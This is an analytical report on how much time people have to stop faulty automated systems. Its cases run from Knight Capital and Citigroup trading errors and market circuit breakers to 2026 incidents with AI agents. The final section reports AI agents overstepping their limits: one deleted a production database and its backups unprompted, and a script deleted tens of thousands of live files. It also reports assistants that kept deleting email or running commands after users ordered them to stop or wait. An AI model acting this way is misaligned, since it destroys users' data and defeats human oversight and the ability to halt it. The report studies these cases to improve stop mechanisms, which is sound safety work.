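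Knight had no procedure for such incidents and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They could have stopped the loss without finding the faulty code, since they only needed to know that the orders were unwanted. Under a rule to disconnect first, most of the diagnosis could have waited until trading had stopped. But without knowing which system was at fault, staff might have had to cut off customers whose orders were fine. An automatic limit would have avoided this choice. Knight already had one for certain strategies in one trading group, but not for the router. Market rules now require trading firms to have a kill switch that cancels all their open orders at once.

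### What each second cost

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average cost of delay:

$460,000,000 / 2,700 seconds ≈ $170,000 a second

or about $10 million a minute. Press reports from August 2012 put the loss at $440 million, which was Knight's first estimate. The company later raised it to $461.1 million, as Wagner reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

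The rate of loss varied greatly around this average. In *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the average, then fell sharply and was nearly normal by 10:15. Losses per second were therefore probably smaller at the start than later. At a constant rate, stopping at 9:35 would have limited the loss to about $51 million. If the rate had climbed steadily from zero until 10:15, the loss by 9:35 would have been about $6 million. The actual losses followed neither pattern, but both suggest that stopping when the exchange phoned would have prevented roughly 90% of the loss or more.

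Some of the loss also depended on what happened after the orders stopped. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reports that Knight lost the money when it sold the shares it had bought by accident. The price it would get for them could still change after 10:15. The exchange cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, which Bloomberg News reported applied to six of the 140 securities reviewed. Trades in nearly all the others could not be reversed once they were made.

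A cost per second is most useful when compared with the cost of stopping for no reason. Knight's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 was $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day. The faulty router lost that much every 27 seconds on average. A manager who sees an unexplained position might have two options: disconnect the whole firm for the rest of the day, or spend five minutes looking for the cause. Disconnecting costs $4.6 million in lost revenue, while waiting costs $51 million if the fault is real, so disconnecting is cheaper on average if at least one such alarm in eleven is real. The true threshold is higher because this calculation leaves out customers who might leave after a false alarm, but disconnecting would still have been the better policy for Knight even with many false alarms. A firm can do this calculation before an incident and write the answer into its procedures.

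### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, to offset a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The FCA, which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, gives the times to the second where possible in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, adds some details in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

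| London time | Citigroup's systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | Show 711 warnings in one box, then a confirmation box with a total of about $196 billion | The trader overrides the warnings and clicks OK |
| 08:56:40 | Begin selling and send 284 alerts to a monitoring desk within six seconds | The desk does not pass the alerts on |
| 09:07 | | The trader sees the wrong position on a risk screen |
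| 09:10:30 | Stop selling | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | | A second monitoring team emails the desk |

By 09:10:30 Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. European share indices dropped briefly during the selling, and the bank lost $48 million.

Automatic controls held back $418 billion of the order, or 94% of the basket. Limits that the trader could not override removed $248 billion before the confirmation box appeared, and the next system rejected another $7 billion. That system was due to spread its selling over the rest of the day, which gave people much more time to stop it. While it was selling, four further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. When the trader cancelled, $24.6 billion could still have been sold.

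The two boxes that asked the trader for confirmation were much less effective. The first showed 18 of its 711 warnings at a time, so reading them all meant going through 40 screens. At two seconds a line, a rate chosen for illustration, that would take about 24 minutes. The trader answered both boxes within 40 seconds. One button overrode every warning the trader was allowed to override, without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because a data feed had failed. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" was the bank's term for that value.

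The same failure had already misled the trader. The field for checking the order's value normally multiplied the number of units by the price, but without the feed it used a price of −1. It showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

The second box's failure is harder to blame on bad design, since the box showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. It would presumably have stayed open as long as the trader liked, so the only risk was a wrong answer, and habit had made one more likely. When a similar warning box failed to prevent an error on the same desk in November 2020, the trader indicated that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that error, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether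 traders' overrides were appropriate. Like a request to approve an agent's actions, a confirmation step can give people unlimited time to stop an action but little real chance of stopping it.

Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion limit on the value of a whole basket, and no trader could override it. The same limit in London would have cancelled the order automatically. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error.

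Once selling began, the order traded for 13 minutes and 50 seconds. The trader took about three-quarters of that time to notice the error, and found it almost by chance while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown a positive exposure of just over $1 billion, but it showed a growing negative exposure of $800 million. Diagnosis was quick because the trader had entered the order a few minutes earlier and knew where to look. Finding the mistake, deciding to cancel and getting the cancellation to work took about three and a half minutes.

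| | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to stop before the first trade | 97 emails over 89 minutes | Two boxes, answered within 40 seconds |
| First trade until somebody responsible noticed | At most about 5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Noticing until trading stopped | About 40 minutes | About 3.5 minutes |
| Average loss per second of trading | $170,000 | $58,000 |

Citigroup's usual monitoring desk was on leave that morning, and the team covering for it normally watched clients' orders. All 284 alerts reached that team's screen, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that they were visibly linked to a single desk and trader. The team answered clients' questions about the falling market, called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, but did not escalate the alerts. If somebody had warned the trader as soon as the last alert arrived, and the remaining steps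 had again taken three and a half minutes, selling would have stopped at about 09:00. Assuming a constant rate of selling, Citigroup would have sold about $360 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion.

The second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and when nobody replied, the team waited four hours before following up. If the trader had not looked at the risk screen, Citigroup might have sold another $2 billion of shares before the team sent that email.

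### Reconstructing a window from order records

Order records can sometimes reveal the start of an incident that nobody saw begin. In May 2021 a software bug at Citigroup sent a stream of repeated orders for one stock to an exchange. The Prudential Regulation Authority reported that the exchange noticed at 14:27 and that Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45. It gave no start time, but it did give the number of orders, 1,066,493, and the approximate rate, 600 a second. Dividing one by the other gives the duration:

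1,066,493 / 600 ≈ 1,777 seconds, or just under 30 minutes

Counting back from 14:45 puts the start of the orders at about 14:15. The exchange therefore took about 12 minutes to notice them, and Citigroup took up to 18 more to stop them. If the true rate was between 550 and 650 a second, the exchange took between 9 and 15 minutes to notice. Citigroup's monitoring raised no alarm because the bug had switched off the control that would have triggered one.

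The same method works for any system that logs its actions, including an AI agent that records the time of each tool call. The log shows when the actions began, how fast they came and when they ended, which is enough to calculate how much harm a stop at any given moment would have prevented. Evidence of what people knew at each moment has to come from other sources, usually their own recollections. The FCA timed the start and end of Citigroup's selling to the second, but the trader's glance at the risk screen only to the minute. It gave no time for the discovery of the typing error or the first attempt to cancel. The final three and a half minutes therefore can't be divided into diagnosis, decision and stop latency, so we can't tell whether the trader or the cancel function was slow. Logging when a supervisor opens an alert and when they first press stop would provide some of the missing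 times.

The evidence about Knight is weaker still. Much of the press reporting on who knew what came from anonymous sources, and the accounts differ even on who ended the trading. According to the report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange called Knight several times and then decided to shut the firm off. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), Knight disabled the program itself. The SEC did not say when Knight removed the code from the seven working servers, so nobody can separate the losses caused by the original fault from those caused by the attempted fix.

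The SEC wrote its order to establish whether Knight's controls met a legal standard, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. John Allspaw, an engineer, argued in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) that the order cannot and should not serve as a post-mortem. His objection matters most for the 97 emails, which are an obvious warning to a reader who knows what happened at 9:30. The order contains little about how they looked to staff at 8:01.

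Published cases are not typical either. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 trading firms, exchanges and other companies in the industry. Every exchange and two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, according to IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012). Few of those errors can have cost close to $460 million, and an error that someone stops within seconds is unlikely to lead to a regulator's report. The published timelines therefore can't be used to estimate how often people stop a faulty program in time.

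## Market rules that set stopping times in seconds

People had minutes to stop the faulty trading at Knight and Citigroup. Some market disturbances end before a person can react, so exchanges and regulators have introduced rules that stop trading automatically or set a deadline for part of the response. The best-known automatic stop lasted five seconds during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and rebounded within about 36 minutes.

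### The pause on 6 May 2010

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon in a joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The table combines the report's timeline with details from *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016). An earlier paper with the same title, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), quotes the timeline at length.

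| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:42 | The fall steepens |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; E-mini prices steady and then recover |
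| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent, down from $39.98 three minutes earlier |
| 2:50 | Accenture trades at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause, mostly in the last three and a half minutes, and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it.

The fund's program was instructed to aim to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. It followed its instructions throughout, so a supervisor checking for departures from them would have found nothing wrong. It is also unclear whether switching the program off would have ended the fall, because CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, calculated that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the last three and a half minutes. The exchange, however, could stop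 all E-mini trading at once.

The published version of Kirilenko and colleagues' study, *The Flash Crash*, describes how the pause works. Software checks whether orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction, or roughly half a percent. If they would, trading stops for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change and cancel orders.

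The pause starts almost immediately because nobody has to notice anything or press a button. It then gives people five seconds to react, which is longer than most drivers take to respond to a takeover request. But a trader who had not been following the market could hardly have worked out in that time why it was falling. The buy orders that arrived during and after the pause probably came from trading programs and from people who were already watching.

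CME Group credits the pause with the recovery because the pause let traders enter the orders that the market lacked. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund started to fall further and further behind at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned once they knew which prices were old.

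The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so the timing fits both explanations. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary and acknowledge that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. Automatic stops trigger when a price has moved unusually far, and some of those moves would have reversed anyway. With only one crash and one pause, nobody can tell how prices would have moved without the pause.

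The pause also covered only futures. Many individual securities kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but a sale at half the 2:40 price stood because it fell short of the 60% threshold. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that the crash grew worse because traders stopped buying in one market and selling in another, which normally keeps prices in line. If so, a pause in a single market could protect that market while separating it further from the others.

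### Price jumps that last less than a second

The E-mini took minutes to fall, but the price of a single share can jump and settle again in a fraction of a second. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched for such jumps in share prices recorded to the millisecond between 2006 and 2011. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, roughly a dozen per trading day across all the stocks. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

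A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically react. A supervisor facing an unfamiliar problem needs far longer, so many events that last more than a second are also too fast for people to stop.

Johnson and colleagues then tested whether the events changed around these thresholds. Among events lasting at least a second, the sizes of the price changes closely followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes a change rarer by the same factor. Market price changes often follow this pattern over longer periods. When they included shorter events, the power law no longer fit well, and the transition came at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They concluded that machines alone set prices below those durations.

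The match with the grandmaster's reaction time is suggestive, but the price data don't show who placed each order. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that it may take data on traders' identities to distinguish their explanation from others, and later studies have proposed several:

- Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. They point in particular to a type of order that can use up the offers on one exchange without first checking for better prices elsewhere.
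- Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of events a single order caused the largest part of the price change. Such an event doesn't need machines reacting to each other, and a person could have placed the order.
- Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and that the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened beforehand. They concluded that the main cause is a brief shortage of orders, whoever is trading.

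Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. Much of the increase came from American Airlines shares, which had 444 events, or 30% of the 2021 total, on a single day when investors who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back.

These objections weaken the claim that fast machines cause the jumps, but the jumps are still too fast for a person to interrupt. The objections suggest acting earlier, when orders start to thin out. It is unknown how much warning that would give, because Henrichs and colleagues tracked the widening gap over price updates before the event rather than seconds. The market also can't be relied on to correct itself. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of prices had almost recovered after one trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades.

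### Limits, bands and pauses

For events this short, a safeguard has to act without a person or prevent the trade from happening, and limits on orders do both. Before an order reaches the market, software rejects it if it exceeds a maximum size or value, or if its price is outside a permitted range. CME Group had limits on credit, order quantity and price in place on the day of the Flash Crash. Such a check does everything a person would otherwise have to do, from noticing the error to pressing stop, but it catches only the kinds of error that somebody anticipated. For example, limits like Citigroup's would not have stopped a thousand small orders for the wrong share.

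Trading pauses give people more time. In June 2010 the SEC approved the first ones for individual stocks. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. By then, some investors had already traded at the bad prices. The present system, described in the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), prevents those trades:

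1. Exchanges set an upper and a lower limit around a stock's recent price and block trades outside them.
2. If the best price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best price at which anyone offers to buy rises to the upper one, a 15-second countdown starts.
3. If somebody accepts or cancels that offer within 15 seconds, there is no pause.
4. Otherwise trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

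The 15 seconds mainly give trading programs and attentive traders a chance to fill a brief gap in orders. The five-minute pause is long enough for a person to investigate. It would cover the time Citigroup's trader needed to stop the sale after noticing the wrong position, about three and a half minutes, but not the 40 minutes Knight's staff needed.

Pauses for the whole market are longer. The National Law Review reports that US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before that time. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold would probably have stopped trading on 6 May 2010, when the broad market was down 9 to 10% on the day at its lowest point. US markets stopped four times under these rules in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”)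 Working Group* (2021).

Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, reported by Markets Media, found that traders who normally supply buy and sell orders become more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one stock. Automatic pauses also respond to real news as well as to errors. The data company Databento recorded several in CME's share-index futures on 9 April 2025, set off by an announcement that the US would pause new tariffs. Such a short delay does little harm when the alarm is false, which is one reason an exchange can make its shortest pauses so sensitive.

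### The EU's five-second alert

The EU also regulates the trading firm's own response. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since January 2018. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a cap on how many times a strategy can run before the system switches itself off and waits for a designated employee to turn it back on. This cap is a form of approval before action, needed only once a program has acted too often.

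A firm must monitor its algorithms in real time while they are trading. The monitoring system must issue an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must have a process for responding "as soon as possible". The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses.

| Safeguard | Time it sets | Effect on the time available or needed |
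|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | None; acts before the order goes out | Replaces the person for errors it covers |
| Price limits on a stock | 15 seconds before a pause | Block trades at extreme prices |
| Pause in one stock | 5 minutes | Lengthens the window |
| Pause in E-mini futures (2010) | 5 seconds | Lengthens the window, mainly for software |
| Pause in the whole market | 15 minutes | Lengthens the window |
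| EU alert | 5 seconds at most | Shortens the wait for a signal |
| EU kill function | "Immediately" | Shortens the time to act and the stop latency |

The five-second limit covers only the time until the alert appears. The standard sets no limit on how long a person then takes to see the alert, understand it and decide what to do. Faster alerts would have made hardly any difference at Citigroup, where they arrived within seconds but nobody passed them on.

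The standard does shorten diagnosis in one way, because firms must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or desk sent each order, something Knight's staff could not do.

Even the alert comes too late for the shortest events. If a price jump lasts 1.5 seconds and the alert takes the full five seconds from when the jump began, the jump has been over for 3.5 seconds by the time anyone can see the warning. The alert is useful against errors that continue, though five seconds at Knight's average rate of loss would still have cost about $850,000. A kill function has a similar limitation, since it cancels waiting orders but doesn't reverse trades.

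### A stop button without a time

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more general. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't specify how quickly the system must halt, how soon a warning must appear or how long a person should have to respond.

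Official guidance has not supplied these numbers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The European technical standard that will cover human oversight was still a confidential draft, with completion planned for the end of the year. The oversight duty is not yet in force either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

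A single time limit would make little sense for the AI Act, which covers both recruitment software and medical devices. A five-second limit is possible in algorithmic trading because the firms do similar things on similar systems. The Act's standards could instead require each provider to estimate the intervention window for the actions its system can take, and to show in tests that people can stop it within that time. Engineers already do this for alarms in chemical plants. Without such a test, a provider could cite a working stop button even if people could never use it in time.

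Stopping a trading program partway through its task may not meet the requirement for a safe state. When the exchange paused the E-mini, the fund had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. It was selling them to protect its other investments, so switching off the program then would have left more than half of that protection missing.

### Language-model agents that trade

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not trading, so Article 14 will not normally apply to an agent that buys and sells shares. The 2017 standard is more relevant because it applies when an investment firm's computer algorithm decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. That description fits a language model as well as a program with fixed rules. A private customer who owns such an agent doesn't have to meet the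 standard, so the protection comes from the broker's and the exchange's checks.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, included AI agents that act without a person's approval among the risks in its 2026 oversight report. The report creates no new requirements and sets no time limit for stopping an agent. No regulator or exchange appears to have published measurements of how long it takes to stop a language-model agent that is placing trades.

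The existing safeguards would treat such an agent's orders like any others. They would reject an order for $444 billion whether a typing error or a language model caused it. They are much less likely to catch an agent that misunderstands its instructions and places a series of modest orders at normal prices, since each order would pass every limit and none would move the market far enough to trigger a pause. Someone would have to notice that the customer didn't want the orders, and the market's rules set no time for doing so.

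## Coding agents and assistants that deleted data

A coding agent often works directly on its user's files and databases, where a deletion can take effect at once, whereas share orders pass through an exchange that can reject them or pause trading. In three incidents in 2026, agents deleted data that their users wanted to keep. The deletion at PocketOS, a small software company, took seconds. A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, heard of a problem only after the last file was deleted. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, saw her assistant deleting email and told it to stop, but it carried on.

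### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. It found login details that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) that held the live customer database. PocketOS rented the volume from the hosting company Railway.

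PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The time of the recovery in the table comes from a press report, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

| Time | Agent and Railway's systems | People |
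|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent decides to delete the volume | |
| About 9 seconds later | The volume and its backups disappear | |
| Within 10 minutes | | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X |
| Saturday morning | | Renters arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data; PocketOS is using a three-month-old backup |
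| About two days after the deletion | | Railway has recovered the data |

The nine-second figure comes from Crane, who published no log and doesn't say whether the count starts at the agent's decision or at its request to Railway. The deletion was a single tool call, so stopping the agent after it had sent the request would have achieved nothing. A person watching had at most nine seconds to act if the count starts at the decision, and probably less if it starts at the request. In the invented email example, nine seconds gave a one-in-five chance of being in time. The earliest visible sign would have been the agent's plan or the command itself, and Crane doesn't mention anyone watching for either.

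It is hard to say at what point the deletion would have become irreversible. At the time, Railway deleted data immediately if the request came through its API, the interface that other programs use, but allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion if someone made it on the website. Crane therefore believed that the last three months of data were gone. However, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed this.

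The rental companies reached an irreversible point on Saturday morning, when their customers turned up. Crane spent that day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and recovering the database later did not undo the disruption. If the deletion happened at 4 p.m. and the first renters arrived at 8 a.m. (times chosen for illustration), Railway had 16 hours to restore the data before most of the harm occurred. Crane used at most ten minutes of that, and the rest of the delay came from finding out whether a recovery was possible and carrying it out.

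Press reports confused these times. Mallett describes a 30-hour outage, as does the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident database entry. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and by then his customers were working again with old data. Mallett also wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic only supplied the model, so the two days in the table are approximate and come from a weak source.

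### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the details come from press reports. The most precise is a Russian article by Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something...").

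InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent had 11 repair tasks on a program for analysing past stock-option data, and that the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs without touching the original. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror, which contained 614 junctions. Junctions look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

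The only measurement is the script's log, which counted 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old copy, and the developer took the other 48,218 to be live files. The 103 seconds are the developer's figure, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss. If both numbers are right, the script deleted live files at an average rate of

48,218 / 103 ≈ 468 files a second

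The table shows how many live files would have survived an earlier stop.

| Stop after | Live files left at a constant rate | Range, depending on the order of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 43,500 (90%) | 42,800 to 48,200 |
| 30 s | 34,200 (71%) | 32,000 to 39,400 |
| 60 s | 20,100 (42%) | 15,900 to 23,200 |

The middle column assumes the script deleted live files at a steady rate from start to finish. The right-hand column assumes only that the total rate was steady, at 539 deletions a second. Its lower figures apply if the script deleted the live files first, and its higher figures apply if the script started with the old copy.

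If a warning had appeared when the script started and the developer had taken 18 seconds to stop it, the average in the email example, more than 80% of the live files would have survived. But the agent sent its warning only after the script had finished, when it told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. This was the only signal the developer received, so the margin was negative even before counting the time needed to read it.

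The developer could in principle have caught the error by reading the script before it ran, but only if they had the junctions in mind. Watching the script run would have helped less, because the developer expected it to delete files. The clearest sign was the number of deletions, which at a steady rate would have passed 7,332, the number of files in the old copy, after about 14 seconds. If the script had counted those files beforehand and stopped at that number, about 87% of the live files would have survived even if nobody had noticed the problem, assuming the script deleted old and live files in an even mix. A limit on the size of a share order is the same kind of safeguard.

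Counting files can also misrepresent the harm. The script destroyed the project's local Git history, the record of earlier versions from which the developer could have restored deleted files, and there was no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Stopping the script just before it reached the history might have saved nearly everything, but after that only the files still on the disk could be saved. Nobody has published when the script destroyed the history, so most of the harm could have become irreversible at any point in the 103 seconds.

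### An assistant that ignored orders to stop

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked hers to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway. She described this on X in February 2026, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quoted her and described her screenshot.

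At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the assistant what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The assistant kept running commands to clear out old email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, where she ended all the processes. By then the assistant had deleted hundreds of messages.

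The times on the messages are measurements, but only to the minute. Her first and last orders to stop were between one and three minutes apart. The stop latency was longer, because she still had to reach the computer, but nobody recorded when the assistant halted. It's unclear how long the assistant had been deleting email before 6:00. She took about a minute to object after she noticed, so the stop latency was probably the largest part of the time needed from then on.

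The software's design explains at least some of the delay. According to OpenClaw's documentation from later in 2026, a message sent while the assistant is working reaches the model by default at the next "model boundary", after the current batch of tool calls. To interrupt a tool call that is already running, the user has to choose a separate "interrupt" setting. An assistant that receives messages only between tool calls would not have received a stop order sent during the 103-second script until every file was gone. Even after receiving it, the model may not comply, because an ordinary message only asks it to stop.

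OpenClaw has phrases that halt the assistant directly. The developers added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, in a version dated 24 February, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), so her messages had probably reached the model as ordinary text. A phrase still works only if it is the whole message, and a person in a hurry may not remember which phrases count.

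Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait. She presumably never had to stop the assistant during those weeks of testing, so she learned nothing about stop latency. A useful test would be to start a long, harmless task, send the stop order from the device the person will be using, and record the time of the last tool call after the order.

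The assistant's reply is not a reliable end point for measuring stop latency. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent not to run anything, and the agent ran more commands after acknowledging the order. A long stop latency also doesn't mean that all the harm was permanent. The comments in Yue's screenshot mention moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore them. Neither Willison nor Windows Central reports whether she did.

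### Why reported incidents can't give a typical window

Like the published trading errors, all three cases became public because nobody stopped the software in time. The OECD's database classifies the PocketOS deletion as an incident because it caused harm.

This selection makes windows look shorter than they are. Suppose that agents attempt 1,000 harmful deletions, half with a 9-second window and half with a 60-second one, and that supervisors respond as in the email example. They stop 20% of the first group and 99% of the second. That leaves 400 failures with a 9-second window and 5 with a 60-second one. Somebody who looked only at the failures would conclude that 99% of harmful deletions have a 9-second window, when the true share is half. In general, the share of failures with a window *w* is proportional to

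(share of all harmful actions with window *w*) × (1 − P(*T* < *w*))

Publicity also affects which cases become known, since a deletion that takes nine seconds attracts more attention than one that takes an afternoon. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of API request. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread about that case on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't make clear whether an agent sent the request.

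Longer windows appear in less prominent reports. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on a Google developer forum, the agent's explanation was that a deletion command had been running for more than 16 minutes. If it was deleting files throughout, the user had far longer to stop it than the other developer did. But the explanation came from the agent, and a command can be idle for most of its running time.

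Incident reports show that an agent can delete data in nine seconds and that an order to stop can fail, and designers can learn from the details. The reports aren't enough to estimate how often either happens, because nobody counts the deletions that people prevented or the far larger number that were harmless. To measure frequency, researchers need records of ordinary use, including an estimate of how many actions can't be undone.

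### Delaying deletion and keeping separate backups

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. Programmers call this method soft deletion. An earlier article by Abdelwahab shows how it works: the software calculates a deletion time, marks the volume with it and waits. Anyone with access can cancel the deletion before that time. The aim, in Abdelwahab's words, is to "make the destructive thing slow" while keeping recovery fast.

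Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, and 48 hours is 288 times as long. Even an owner who checked once a day would be in time, but a volume deleted at 5 p.m. on a Friday would be permanently gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday. People usually notice the loss of a live database sooner because its users complain, but an archive that nobody opens for a month could disappear unnoticed.

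Delaying deletion also has drawbacks. The customer or the host has to store the unwanted data for longer, and someone who needs to erase personal information immediately can't do so. A service that relied on the deleted volume stays down until a person cancels the deletion. In the PocketOS case, a person testing the delay on Railway's website would have found a 48-hour window, but the agent's route had none. An engineer should therefore measure the window separately for each route to the same action.

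A separate backup works even if the original is permanently lost, but any changes made since the last copy are lost. With hourly copies, the average loss is half an hour of work, plus the time it takes to restore. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old, because Railway stored the newer ones in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab reports that the company now delays deleting backups as well.

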